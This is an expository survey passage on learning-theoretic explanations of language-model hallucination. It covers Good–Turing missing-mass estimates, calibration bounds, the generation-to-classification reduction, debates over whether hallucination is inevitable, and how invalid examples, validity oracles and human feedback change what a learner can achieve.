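Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, study arbitrary facts, which a learner cannot infer from other facts. Their example is a sentence about what a certain Alexa Wilkins ate for lunch last Tuesday, and where and why. By contrast, a model can learn the rule for comparing numbers, so there is no statistical reason for it to get 17 < 252,395 wrong.

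Suppose people write about the birthdays of 1,000 people equally often, and a learner sees 1,609 of these sentences, drawn at random. It will typically see the birthdays of about 800 people and miss the other 200. The next sentence therefore has about a 20% chance, called the missing mass, of giving a birthday the learner has not seen.

The learner can estimate the missing mass without data on how often people write about each person. It divides the number of facts that appear exactly once by the number of training sentences. In this example, about 322 birthdays appear once, so the estimate is 322/1,609, or about 20%. Alan Turing devised the method, and I. J. Good published it in 1953.

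If one sentence is removed at random from the sample, the other 1,608 lack its fact exactly when that fact appeared only once. The chance of this is the share of sentences whose fact appears once. The estimate works because a new sentence has almost the same chance of stating a fact that the full sample lacks. With a million examples, the estimate is within 0.6 percentage points of the missing mass with probability at least 99%, whatever the distribution.

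The estimate divides the 322 birthdays by the number of sentences, which gives 20%, rather than by the number of birthdays that the learner has seen, which would give 40%.

### What calibration means for a generator

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which the forecast is 30%. Kalai and Vempala extend this idea to generators by grouping all the statements to which a model gives the same probability. The model is calibrated if, in each group, this probability equals the average probability of the group's statements in real text.

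In the birthday example, each true sentence has a probability of 1/1,000 in real text. Suppose a model knows all the names and gives 1/1,000 to each of the 800 birthdays it has seen. It spreads the remaining 20% of the probability evenly over all 365 dates for each of the other 200 people, so each of these 73,000 sentences gets 1/365,000. The model is calibrated because these sentences also have a total probability of 20% in real text, where all of it falls on the 200 true ones. But 364 out of 365 of the model's guesses about the 200 people are wrong, so its overall error rate is 19.9%.

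Calibration alone does not cause errors. A perfect copy of the training distribution is calibrated and makes no errors. Calibration also does not make a model useful, since a forecaster who gives the annual average chance of rain every day is calibrated too. The definition of calibration here applies to whole statements rather than single words. Kalai and Vempala note that trigram models, which predict each word from the previous two, are naturally calibrated word by word but mostly produce gibberish.

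### Kalai and Vempala's bound

Kalai and Vempala assume that every training document is true and contains at most one fact, and that far more plausible statements are false than true. They also assume that, after training, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and have the same expected frequency in text. With n training documents, the following then holds with probability at least 99%:

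hallucination rate ≥ share of training facts that appear once − miscalibration − 300 × (true statements ÷ false statements) − 7/√n

Miscalibration is the total variation distance between the model and the distribution obtained by averaging the real probabilities within each of the model's groups. It is zero for a calibrated model.

The total probability a calibrated model gives to unseen statements can be only slightly lower than their total probability in real text. Averaging within groups can move only a little probability from unseen statements to seen ones, because the learner has seen so few of the plausible statements. Very few unseen statements are true, and the model cannot favour those that are, so nearly all of this probability falls on falsehoods.

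The third term can make the bound useless. Each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, so the term is 300/364, or 82%. If 20% of facts appear once, the bound is negative and implies nothing about the error rate. Knowing a person's birthday rules out 364 other statements, so unseen statements are not equally likely to be true. Kalai and Vempala allow for unequal chances, but the third term then grows in proportion to the inequality. The bound is more informative for statements about lunches, where there may be millions of false combinations of food and restaurant for every true one.

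Kalai and Vempala point out that titles of books and articles usually appear many times, on authors' web pages, in CVs and in indexes. Few appear only once, so the bound does not explain the invented references for which early chatbots were notorious. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited model capacity may be a cause.

They also show that the bound cannot be made much stronger. A calibrated generator can spread a share of its probability equal to the Good–Turing estimate evenly over unseen statements, and the rest evenly over seen ones. Its hallucination rate is then at most the estimate, and its miscalibration shrinks as the sample grows.

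Das and Srivastava find that the second step of the argument, from producing unseen statements to making errors, does not need calibration. If at most one unseen statement in a million can be true, then with probability at least 99%, at least 99.99% of the probability that a model gives to unseen statements falls on falsehoods. Calibration matters because it forces the model to produce unseen statements, so giving it up reduces errors only if the model then produces fewer of them. A model that gives unseen statements 40% of its probability instead of 20% is also miscalibrated, and it errs about twice as often.

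Without the assumption about equal expected frequencies, the third term in Kalai and Vempala's bound grows with the number of training documents. If one unseen statement in a million can be true, the bound becomes trivial after about a million documents, which might mislead readers into thinking that a large enough corpus removes the problem. Das and Srivastava's bound avoids this because it does not depend on the size of the corpus. But when they restate it in terms of the missing mass, they have to divide the missing mass by the number of facts plus one, which makes the bound close to zero if there are a billion facts.

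### Turning a generator into a classifier

Kalai and colleagues generalise the result in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* by relating errors in generating text to errors in recognising valid text. They published a revised version in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). The argument uses these definitions:

- V is the set of valid strings, and E is the set of errors. Together they make up a finite set of plausible strings, and |V| and |E| are their sizes.
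- p is the distribution of the training text, which gives errors a probability of zero, and p̂ is the trained model.
- err is the model's error rate, the total probability that p̂ gives to E.
- The test consists of strings to classify as valid or invalid. Half of them come from p, and the other half are errors drawn uniformly from E.
- The classifier accepts a string as valid if p̂ gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and otherwise rejects it. Its misclassification rate on the test is err_iiv, where "iiv" stands for "is it valid".
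- T is the set of strings that the classifier accepts, and δ is the difference between the probabilities that p̂ and p give to T, ignoring the sign.

For every p and p̂ of this kind:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

In the calibrated birthday model, there are 1,000 valid sentences and 364,000 errors, so the threshold is 1/364,000. The 800 sentences the model has seen each have a probability of 1/1,000, which is above the threshold. The other 73,000 sentences it can produce each have a probability of 1/365,000, which is just below it. The classifier's only mistakes are therefore the 200 valid sentences it rejects. These make up 20% of the valid half of the test, so err_iiv is 10%. Both p and p̂ give T a probability of 80%, so δ is zero. The bound is 20% − 0.3% − 0 = 19.7%, and the model's actual error rate is 19.9%.

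The proof treats strings above and below the threshold separately:

1. Suppose an error is above the threshold, so that the classifier wrongly accepts it. The model gives it a probability of more than 1/|E|, and the test gives it half of 1/|E|. The model therefore produces such errors more than twice as often as they appear in the test, so they add at least twice the false-positive part of err_iiv to err.
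2. The classifier's other mistakes are valid strings below the threshold. Let b be the probability that the training text gives to them. Only half the test comes from the training text, so they add b/2 to err_iiv.
3. The model gives strings below the threshold a total probability of at least b − δ. Valid strings can account for only a little of this, since there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest, at least b − δ − |V|/|E|, falls on errors.
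4. Adding the errors above and below the threshold gives the inequality.

The proof holds regardless of how the model works or why the classifier fails. The classifier may fail because the facts are arbitrary or because the model is poor, as with a trigram model, whose predictions late in a sentence cannot depend on whether it began with "She" or "He". Kalai and colleagues also consider questions that ask for the decryption of a coded message. The answer follows from a rule, but no efficient program can find it if the code is secure. A calibrated model trained on text that answers such questions will therefore often answer wrongly.

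### Why pretraining keeps δ small

Pretraining minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log p̂(x) over strings x from the training distribution. Suppose we multiply the model's probability for every string in T by a factor s, then rescale all the probabilities to sum to 1. The derivative of the loss with respect to s at s = 1 is p̂(T) − p(T), which equals δ up to sign. If T has a probability of 90% under the model but 80% under the training distribution, making s slightly smaller than 1 lowers the loss. A model at a minimum of the loss therefore has δ = 0, provided it is flexible enough to make this adjustment.

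This argument uses the loss on the whole distribution, whereas training uses a sample. A model that memorised the 1,609 birthday sentences and produced nothing else would fit its sample better than the calibrated model. It would give the 800 known birthdays a probability of 100% instead of 80%, so δ would be 20%. But it would give the other 200 birthdays a probability of zero, which makes its loss on fresh text infinite. The case for a small δ therefore applies to models that predict new text well, which developers check using held-out text.

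### Birthday questions and the singleton rate

When the model responds to prompts, Kalai and colleagues replace |V|/|E| with the largest number of valid responses to any prompt divided by the smallest number of wrong responses to any prompt. A birthday question has two valid responses, the correct date and an abstention, and 364 wrong ones, so this term is 2/364, or about 0.5%.

They then assume that the right answer to each question is equally likely to be any of the possible responses, independently of all other questions. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that the training data answers exactly once, divided by the number N of training examples. Examples that say "I don't know" do not count as answers. For birthdays, the following holds with probability at least 99%:

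err ≥ sr − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Kalai and colleagues give the example that if 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of them. They define this 20%, the singleton rate, as a share of training examples, not of people. If 20 people's birthdays appear once each and 80 people's appear ten times each, a fifth of the people have birthdays that appear once, but the singleton rate is only 20/820, or 2.4%.

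The guaranteed minimum error rate also depends on the sample size. For a calibrated model and a singleton rate of 20%, it is 18.9% with a billion examples and 7.7% with a million. With 10,000 examples, the bound doesn't guarantee any errors.

The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, uses the fact that the training data contain no information about the answers to unseen questions. Those answers can therefore be treated as if they were chosen at random after training. Suppose the classifier accepts 73 of the 365 dates for an unseen person. It then has an 80% chance of rejecting the right date, and on average it accepts 20% of the wrong dates. Half the test dates are right and half are wrong, so the classifier is wrong 50% of the time. The result is the same however many dates it accepts. Twice the misclassification rate is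 therefore at least the missing mass, apart from chance variation, and the singleton rate estimates the missing mass.

Adding examples of "I don't know" to the training text would not eliminate these errors, because a calibrated model only reproduces how often such answers appear in the text. If 60% of the answers to birthday questions in the text give a date and 40% are "I don't know", a calibrated model that has no information about a person still gives a date 60% of the time. The writers abstained when they themselves did not know the date, regardless of whether the model would have information about it.

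### How the choice of errors affects the bound

There is no standard distribution over errors, so the bound depends on Kalai and colleagues' choice of a uniform one. They also let an engineer leave some invalid strings out of the test, though these still count as errors when the model produces them. The following table compares different tests on the same calibrated birthday model, whose true error rate is 19.9%.

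| Errors in the test | Valid strings ÷ errors in the test | Misclassification rate | Lower bound on the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 364 wrong dates for each person | 0.3% | 10% | 19.7% |
| Ten wrong dates for each person | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| One wrong date for each person | 100% | 50% | 0 |
| All the wrong dates and 9 × 10⁴² strings of gibberish | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

With one wrong date per person, the test has as many valid strings as errors, and the second term of the bound cancels the first. In the last row, the second term is negligible, but almost every error is gibberish, which the classifier rejects, so its failure on birthdays no longer affects the misclassification rate. The bound is therefore informative only if the test contains many errors that the model can't distinguish from valid strings.

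The errors in the test don't have to be equally likely. If the most likely one has probability M, the same proof works with a threshold of M, and |V| × M replaces |V|/|E|. Suppose one popular myth makes up half the errors drawn. Then M is 1/2, and with 1,000 valid strings |V| × M is 500, so the bound is vacuous even if the other half is spread over all the wrong birthdays. Leaving the myth out of the test restores the bound.

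The model's error rate does not depend on this choice, whereas a false-positive rate does. Every choice gives a true lower bound on the model's error rate, though a bad choice can make the theorem uninformative.

The version with prompts has a similar weakness, because its second term combines the prompt with the most valid responses and the prompt with the fewest wrong ones. Adding a single true-or-false question to a set of birthday questions raises the term from 0.5% to at least 100%. The theorem is therefore more useful when applied to one type of question at a time.

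For questions with exactly one valid response and no option to abstain, Kalai and colleagues prove a separate bound that holds even with two choices. The proof uses a threshold chosen at random between 0 and 1. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a true-or-false question a probability of 70%. A random threshold rejects the right answer 30% of the time and accepts the wrong one 30% of the time, so the misclassification rate is 30%, the same as the model's error rate. Some fixed threshold must misclassify no more often than the random one. With two choices, the model therefore errs at least as often as the best threshold misclassifies.

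### The dispute over "inevitable"

Kalai and Vempala write in their title that calibrated models "must" hallucinate, but they add that this does not make hallucination inevitable. In a summary for OpenAI, Kalai and colleagues likewise call inevitability a common misconception, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. Other researchers argue that hallucination is inevitable, but they mean different things by "inevitable".

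| Argument | What is unavoidable | Does abstaining avoid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | errors at about the rate of the missing mass, if the model is calibrated | yes, but the model is then miscalibrated |
| Computability | infinitely many errors in some possible world | only if "I don't know" counts as correct |
| Open world | some errors by any system that generalises to new situations | yes, but the system then generalises less |
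| Limited memory | accepting falsehoods or forgetting facts | yes, but the model must also refuse some facts it has seen |

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which pretraining produces. A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors. If that response makes up 5% of the training text but the model gives it a probability of 100%, then the model's miscalibration, δ, is 95% and the lower bound no longer implies any errors. The paper also describes a more useful model, which combines a calculator with a database of questions and answers and says "I don't know" to everything else.

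A model can avoid errors without being that badly calibrated. Suppose the training text always answers birthday questions, and a model gives the right date for the 800 people it has seen and abstains on the other 200. It never errs, and δ is 20%, the same as the missing mass. So the theorem is consistent with a model that answers every question it has the data for, provided it can identify those questions.

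**Computability.** Ziwei Xu and colleagues argued in 2024 that every language model hallucinates in some possible world. In outline, they number all computable models and all questions, then define a world where the correct answer to the first question is one the first model does not give, the correct answer to the second is one neither of the first two models gives, and so on. In this world, the tenth model is wrong on every question from the tenth onward, and every other model is likewise wrong from its own number onward.

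Bowen Xu's *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) describes this argument and a reply by Suzuki and colleagues, who show that, with enough good data and a suitable algorithm, a model's probability of error can be as close to zero as one likes even if it errs on infinitely many inputs. For example, a model that errs only on questions longer than a million words errs on infinitely many questions but almost never in practice.

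Bowen Xu also objects that the proof counts "I don't know" as an error and requires infinitely many questions. Real models accept inputs of limited length, so a model with enough data and memory could in theory store every answer. This second objection matters little in practice, since there are far too many strings of even 30 letters and spaces to store. A larger problem for predicting errors is that the computability argument proves only that each model makes errors in some possible world, without giving any reason to think that the actual world is such a world.

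Bowen Xu's argument concerns systems in an open world, where they face situations unlike those in their training data. He distinguishes false memorisation, where a model contradicts its training data, from false generalisation, where it wrongly extends past patterns to new cases. Developers can in principle correct the first kind, because the training data is finite. He considers the second kind inevitable, because no amount of past experience guarantees that a pattern will continue. He illustrates this with Bertrand Russell's turkey, which is fed every morning and expects to be fed again on the day it is slaughtered.

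He argues that training a second model to detect errors doesn't solve this, because the detector also has to generalise to new cases. He also rejects abstention as a general solution. A system that knows that 1 + 1 = 2 and that x × 2 = x + x should be able to work out 1 × 2, even if it has never seen the answer.

This argument is about induction, and it doesn't rule out a system that generalises where a rule is reliable, as in arithmetic, and abstains on birthdays it has never seen. Such a system could still err if a rule that had always worked stopped working, but the argument doesn't show how often that would happen. Kalai and colleagues' claim that a model can avoid hallucination by answering less is compatible with Bowen Xu's claim that no system can avoid it while generalising as widely as an intelligent system should.

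**Limited memory.** The model that abstains on 200 birthdays has to remember exactly which 800 it has seen. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, show that this can be difficult even in a "closed world", where a model may treat every statement it hasn't seen as false. Their model, which need not be calibrated, stores a random set of facts in a limited number of bits, then gives a confidence score to any statement a user asks about.

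When facts are rare among plausible statements, the memory needed per fact provably depends on how different the scores for facts and non-facts have to be, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A memory that answers only yes or no, accepts every fact and wrongly accepts a share ε of non-facts needs log₂(1/ε) bits per fact. Halving ε therefore requires one more bit per fact.

For example, suppose a billion out of a trillion possible telephone numbers are in use. Storing the list exactly takes about 11.4 bits per number. With only seven bits per number, a memory can accept every number in use if it also accepts one in 128 of the others. That false-positive rate is under 1%, but it amounts to 7.8 billion wrong numbers, so almost nine out of ten numbers that the memory accepts are not in use.

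Guo and Li show that when cross-entropy loss measures the error, a model with limited memory does best by giving high confidence to all the facts and the same high confidence to some non-facts, instead of forgetting some facts or assigning a little uncertainty to every statement. A stricter threshold for accepting statements does not overcome this limit, because it reduces false positives only by rejecting more facts.

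The result depends on the loss, which averages errors over facts and non-facts separately. Because there are many non-facts, each one gets little weight. A memory designed to produce no false positives, but allowed to miss some facts, could recognise about two thirds of the numbers in use with the same seven bits.

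## What invalid examples and validity queries add

The limits on identification and breadth apply to learners that see only valid text. A learner can get information about invalid text from strings marked as invalid, or by choosing a string and querying an oracle, such as a person or a compiler, to find out whether it is valid.

### Labels for every string

Gold's 1967 work also covered a learner that sees every string in the universe, one at a time, each correctly labeled as valid or invalid. This learner can identify every countable collection by naming the first candidate that agrees with all the labels so far. This works because the labels eventually rule out every wrong candidate listed before the correct language K.

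Consider again the collection containing the set of all integers and every set "all integers from −s up", which no learner can identify from positive examples. Suppose K is "all integers from 0 up". No positive example can rule out the larger candidates. A label marking −1 as invalid rules them all out, because each contains −1.

Once a learner can identify K, a generator can output any unseen string of K and nothing else, so it achieves both validity and exact breadth. Kalavasis and colleagues show that this also works with random labelled examples, and that the chance of failure falls exponentially as the number of examples grows.

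The theorem assumes that every string, valid or invalid, has some chance of appearing with its label. The distribution over invalid strings therefore affects how soon the learner succeeds, but no longer whether it does. If −1 makes up one in a thousand of the labelled strings, the chance that 10,000 examples all miss it is about 1 in 22,000. If it makes up one in a billion, the chance falls that low only after ten billion examples.

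### Detecting a generator's errors

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, ask whether a program could learn to tell if a generator hallucinates. An adversary chooses K, the set of valid strings, and G, the set of strings the generator can output. It then lists the strings of K one at a time. After each one, the detector may test whether particular strings are in G, and then decides whether G contains any string outside K. The detector succeeds if its decisions are correct from some step onward.

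With valid examples only, detection is possible for a countable collection exactly when identification is. The proof converts each kind of program into the other:

- **From identification to detection.** At step t, the detector takes the candidate that the identifier names and checks the first t strings of the universe. If any of them is in G but not in the candidate, the detector reports a hallucination. Once the identifier has settled on K, the detector will find any invalid string in G after finitely many steps.
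- **From detection to identification.** The learner runs the detector on each candidate, as if that candidate were G. If a candidate contains K and other strings too, the detector eventually reports a hallucination. If it lacks a string of K, the examples eventually rule it out. K passes both tests, so the learner names the first candidate that passes both.

Therefore, no detector exists for the collection that contains the set of all integers and, for each s, the set of all integers from −s up. Karbasi and colleagues also say that no detector exists for the collection containing the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on, but this example is mistaken. If K is the set of multiples of n, the greatest common divisor of the examples eventually equals n, so a learner can identify K.

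The task is difficult only because G may be infinite. For a single string, a detector can label it invalid until it appears among the examples, which is eventually correct for every string. In practice, this rule would reject every true sentence that nobody had written yet, so a detector that succeeds in the limit can still be far from what a user needs.

Correct labels for every string make detection possible for every countable collection. The detector reports a hallucination as soon as it sees a string in G labeled "invalid", and otherwise reports none. It doesn't use the list of candidates, so it works even if K is not on the list. But it can't infer that an unlabeled string is invalid, so it finds an error only when that exact string is labeled. A report of hallucination is therefore certain, while the absence of a report means only that no string in G has been labeled "invalid" yet.

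A standard language model gives every string some probability, so G contains every string and the answer is known in advance. Karbasi and colleagues suggest studying a looser question, whether the density of errors exceeds some threshold.

### Asking about a model's own outputs

In *Actively Avoiding Nonsense*, Hanneke and colleagues give the learner random valid examples and an invalidity oracle, which the learner can query to check whether a string is invalid. For LaTeX formulas, a compiler could serve as the oracle.

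The learner's results are compared with a class Q of generators, such as the uniform distributions over rectangles. Q need not contain the training distribution. With probability at least 3/4, the learner must produce a generator that meets two conditions:

- At most a fraction ε₂ of its outputs are invalid.
- Its loss on fresh valid text is at most ε₁ higher than that of the best generator in Q that never produces anything invalid.

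In the simplest version, the loss is the share of valid text that the generator can't produce. In the earlier example with an L-shaped valid region, maximum likelihood chose a rectangle that was mostly invalid. With the oracle, a learner can test random outputs from every rectangle whose sides pass through training points and keep the one that covers the most examples without producing errors.

This becomes impractical in higher dimensions. A box in d dimensions has 2d sides, so 100 training points define up to 100²ᵈ boxes, which is 10⁸ in two dimensions and 10⁴⁰ in ten.

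Hanneke and colleagues prove that a proper learner, which must output a member of Q, needs exponentially many queries. In their construction, each string is a list of d yes-or-no features, and every training example has exactly one feature. A third of the features form a hidden set. A string is valid if it has fewer than d/6 features or all its features are in the hidden set. To match the best valid box, the learner has to find the hidden set, and the training examples give no information about it.

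The proof uses a list of e^(d/216) possible hidden sets, any two of which share fewer than d/6 features. A query is informative only if the queried string has at least d/6 features, and such a string fits inside at most one set on the list. The answer "invalid" therefore rules out at most one set. With d = 10,000 features, the list has about 10²⁰ sets.

A simpler example shows why it helps to allow generators outside Q. Suppose generator i outputs 0 half the time and i half the time, for each i from 1 to a million. Only 0 and one other number are valid, and all the training examples are 0. A proper learner has to search for the other valid number, which takes about 500,000 queries on average. An improper learner can output 0 every time.

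### How the improper learner works

Hanneke and colleagues' general algorithm for improper learners works in rounds:

1. Find the generator in Q that best fits the training examples, among those that cannot produce any string already known to be invalid.
2. Draw outputs from it and ask the oracle about each one. If all are valid, return this generator.
3. Otherwise, add the invalid outputs to the list of known errors and start the next round.
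4. If no generator has passed after a fixed number R of rounds, choose one of the R generators at random. Draw a string from it and output the string only if the generator from some later round could also produce it. Otherwise, output a fixed valid string instead.

The filter in the last step removes nearly all errors. If a later generator could produce many of the chosen generator's invalid outputs, some of those outputs would almost certainly have appeared among the queries, and the learner would have excluded that later generator. The errors that any one later generator could also produce therefore make up less than a fraction ε₂/R of the chosen generator's output. Since there are fewer than R later generators, these errors total less than a fraction ε₂ of the output.

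The filter also removes little valid text. It removes a valid string only if the chosen generator is the last one that can produce it. Each string has at most one such generator, so choosing one of R generators at random loses at most 1/R of the valid text on average.

Tzamos, in *Learning from Positive Examples*, illustrates the idea with the training examples 3, 5, 13 and 89. All four are primes in the Fibonacci sequence, where each number is the sum of the two before it. Suppose the learner first tries "prime", and the oracle accepts 5 and 13 but rejects 7. Since 7 is not a Fibonacci number, the learner can try "Fibonacci" next, and the oracle accepts 13 but rejects 8 and 21. Each rule alone allows invalid numbers, but the learner can draw a prime and output it only if it is also a Fibonacci number. This excludes 7, 8 and 21 and keeps all the training examples.

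The number of queries grows with the logarithm of the size of Q. Suppose Q has a million generators, and the learner is allowed to make errors in 10% of outputs and lose 10 percentage points of coverage. The constants in the proof then give 320 rounds of about 69,000 queries each, or 22 million in total. With a trillion generators, the total is 36 million. A compiler could process that many queries, but a team of human raters would find it hard.

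The guarantee doesn't apply if every generator in Q makes some errors, as neural language models without truncation do. Hanneke and colleagues also compare the learner with the best generator whose error rate is at most α, and allow the learner an error rate of α + ε₂. The number of queries is still polynomial, but they leave open whether the learner can be computationally efficient. In this version, the fixed valid string can be a dummy symbol, and outputting it amounts to abstaining.

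### Certifying a sample with a few questions

The learner Valiant defined in 1984 may also ask whether a string is valid, but it must have no false positives. In *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?*, Hanneke and colleagues determine which collections such a learner can learn.

Queries don't help with the earlier collection over a million points, where the candidates are the whole universe and every set that omits one point. If K is the whole universe, the oracle accepts every point the learner queries, but any point the learner has neither seen nor queried could still be the one K omits. To cover 90% of a uniform target safely, the learner must see or query 900,000 points.

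Suppose we remove the whole universe from the candidates and add 20 index strings to the universe. The valid index strings encode the number of the missing point in binary. A learner without queries may never see these strings, so the collection is still unlearnable from positive examples alone. A learner with queries can identify the missing point by checking all 20 index strings, and can then include all the other points.

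Hanneke and colleagues generalise this difference with what they call an adaptive-query compression scheme. For a sample of valid strings, the scheme is a plan for asking questions, each of which may depend on earlier answers. Every candidate that agrees with the answers must contain the whole sample, whatever those answers are. The size of the scheme is the largest number of questions it can take.

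Twenty questions are enough to certify a sample of any size when the index strings are available, but a sample of 500,000 points may otherwise need 500,000 questions, because each "yes" certifies only one point. For strings of d bits, a collection is learnable in Valiant's model exactly when every possible sample has a scheme whose size grows no faster than a fixed power of d.

To use a small scheme, a learner draws a sample, asks the questions, and outputs the strings that belong to every candidate agreeing with the answers. Like the closure, this output contains no invalid string. It also contains the whole sample, and overfitting is not a danger because the output depends only on the questions and answers. With q questions, there are at most 2^((d+1)(q+1)) possible outputs. For d = 20 and q = 20, the formula for finite collections then shows that about 3,100 examples are enough to keep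 omissions to at most 10% with 95% probability.

Conversely, Hanneke and colleagues show that every learnable collection has a learner that outputs exactly what its examples and answers certify. They run this learner on random draws from the sample and turn each draw into a question. The learner covers most of what it draws from, so the answers certify a constant share of the sample. Repeating this on the remainder certifies the whole sample in a number of rounds that grows only logarithmically with the sample size. If each round certified half, a million strings would take about 20 rounds.

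The theorem places Valiant's model strictly between learning from positive examples alone and PAC learning. A collection with a large VC dimension d is hard to learn in any case, because the learner needs at least (d − 1)/9 examples or queries. For eight billion birthdays, with every combination of dates possible, the minimum is about 890 million.

### Half-planes and the corners of a triangle

Half-planes are not learnable from positive examples alone, but the same paper shows that queries make them learnable. The learner starts with the convex hull of its sample, which is a polygon. At each corner, it extends the two sides that meet there and adds a third line beyond or touching the rest of the polygon, forming a triangle that contains the whole sample.

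At least one of these triangles lies entirely inside K. If we slide the boundary line of K towards the polygon without turning it, the two first touch at a corner. The two sides at that corner point away from the boundary, so the triangle between them is on the valid side.

The learner doesn't know which corner this is, but it can check a triangle with three validity queries, one for each corner. If all three corners are valid, so is the whole triangle, because a half-plane contains the segment between any two of its points.

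For example, suppose the polygon is a square with corners (1, 1), (3, 1), (1, 3) and (3, 3), and K contains every point with a height above 0. If the learner begins at (3, 3), its triangle has corners (3, 3), (3, −1) and (−1, 3), and the oracle rejects (3, −1). If it begins at (1, 1), the triangle has corners (1, 1), (5, 1) and (1, 5), and the oracle accepts all three. These three answers certify the whole triangle, including every example in the square, however many there are.

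The gain is large when the examples lie on a circle, where the convex hull misses almost every new example. Each of the triangle's three sides can cut off at most the arc between two neighbouring examples. With 1,000 examples, each of these arcs is typically at most about 0.75% of the circle, so the triangle misses at most about 2.3% in total.

In d dimensions, the learner uses simplices, which have d + 1 corners, instead of triangles. Hanneke and colleagues show that the number of examples and queries grows only polynomially with d. Their algorithm doesn't run in polynomial time, and they leave open whether any algorithm does.

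Half-spaces are still unlearnable on the Boolean cube, where every point is a string of d bits. A flat cut can remove any single corner of the cube and keep all the others, so the candidates include the whole cube and every set that omits one corner. This is the same as the million-point problem, but with 2ᵈ points. In the plane, the learner could ask about points far from any example, such as (5, 1), but on the cube it can ask only about corners, and finding that a few are valid doesn't show that the rest are.

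### Questions that never stop

Charikar and Pabbaraju introduced a version of generation in the limit in which the learner can ask a question about K after each example. Bai, Panigrahi and Zhang prove in *Language Generation in the Limit: Noise, Loss, and Feedback* (2025) that a generator gains nothing from these queries if it asks only finitely many.

A generator without validity queries can simulate a generator that makes finitely many of them. At every step it restarts the simulation and answers each query "yes" if the string has appeared among the examples and "no" otherwise. Every valid string appears eventually, so the first answer becomes permanently correct, then the second, and so on. Once all the answers are correct, the simulation matches the original. The same argument works for identification.

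With unlimited validity queries, a learner can identify every countable collection by asking about all strings in order. The time this takes depends on K but not on the order of the examples. Suppose K is the multiples of 5, and the other candidates are the set of all integers, the multiples of 2 and the multiples of 4. An adversary can delay a learner without queries for as long as it likes by listing only multiples of 20. A learner that asks about 1, 2, 3 and 4 finds all four invalid, which rules out every other candidate.

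Unlimited queries also make generation possible for some uncountable collections. Hanneke, Karbasi, Mehrotra and Velegkas proved that generation in this setting requires a countable list of infinite sets such that every candidate contains at least one of them. Mansouri and colleagues show that, given such a list, the generator can also be stable. It queries every string in order and outputs the first set on the list that contains no rejected string. Every set listed before the first subset of K contains an invalid string, so the oracle's answers eventually eliminate all of these sets.

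This works for the earlier pair of collections whose union has no generator. Each language in the union contains all but finitely many of the negative integers or all but finitely many of the positive ones. The list can be the integers above 0, those below 0, those above 1, those below −1 and so on. If K is all positive integers except 3, the generator settles on the integers above 3. For the collection of all infinite sets of positive integers, no such list exists, and even unlimited queries don't help.

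Queries don't always let a generator certify its output. If K is the set of all positive integers and the other candidates each omit one integer, the oracle always answers "yes", and as far as the generator can tell, K may omit any number it hasn't yet seen. If the set of all positive integers is not a candidate, the first "no" identifies K, and the generator can then certify its output.

Mansouri and colleagues found that a learner may be unable to certify that any infinite set is valid, even if it could identify K without queries. For example, suppose K contains exactly one number from each of the pairs {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5, 6} and so on, and the odd number in only finitely many of them. No possible K contains another, so positive examples eventually rule out every wrong one. But finitely many answers show which number K contains in only finitely many pairs and give no information about the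 rest, so the learner can never be certain that an infinite set contains only valid numbers.

### Does this explain why post-training works?

After a language model learns from text, developers usually train it further on feedback. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare the model's outputs, and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. Kalavasis and colleagues see their theorem as further theoretical evidence for the benefits of human feedback. Karbasi and colleagues say their results help explain why methods like RLHF have become indispensable for reliability.

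The theorems assume better feedback than developers have:

| Setting | Strings with labels | Number of labels | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold's learner and the detector | every string | unlimited | none |
| Invalidity oracle | the learner's own outputs | finite | none |
| Valiant's model | any the learner chooses | finite | none |
| Post-training | mostly the model's own outputs | finite | some |

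Labelling every string is impractical. At a billion labels per second, labelling the roughly 9 × 10⁴² 30-character strings of letters and spaces would take about 3 × 10²⁶ years. Feedback that stops after finitely many queries does not expand what a learner can achieve in the limit.

Finitely many queries can still make a large difference when the training text is finite, as the results on half-planes and the invalidity oracle show. The proof that finitely many queries add nothing relies on an endless sequence of valid examples that eventually includes every valid string. The results for finite text give weaker guarantees than exact breadth, and they need a structure in which one answer shows whether many strings are valid. Arbitrary facts such as birthdays lack this structure, since a label on one person's birthday gives no information about anyone else's.

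In theory, validity labels on the model's own outputs can be enough. Suppose a learner always names the first candidate language that no answer or example has contradicted, and asks in order whether that language's strings are valid. If the candidate is wrong, the learner will eventually ask about an invalid string it contains or see a training example it lacks. The learner therefore identifies every countable collection of languages while asking only about strings it would output itself.

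Validity queries must continue as the model changes. Hanneke and colleagues' algorithm queries the invalidity oracle again for each new generator, because the previous generator's errors don't show which errors the next will make. A developer who collects ratings for one model and then trains extensively on them has no such check on the resulting model.

Gold's learner permanently rejects K after a single wrong label. If 1% of labels are wrong, the chance that 1,000 labels are all correct is about 1 in 23,000. The learner can handle a finite number of wrong labels if it extends its list of candidates as it would for finitely many invalid examples. This doesn't work if wrong labels keep arriving at a fixed rate forever.

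Repeated ratings can reduce independent mistakes. If five raters are each independently wrong 10% of the time, their majority is wrong about 0.9% of the time. But a majority doesn't correct a misconception that most raters share. A learner that fits such ratings perfectly learns what raters accept, which may include falsehoods. Karbasi and colleagues leave detection with noisy negative examples as an open problem, and Mansouri and colleagues do the same for certification with corrupted data.

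Comparisons between outputs also contain less information than validity labels. If a rater prefers one wrong birthday to another, the comparison doesn't show that both are wrong, and training on it makes the model more likely to output one of them.

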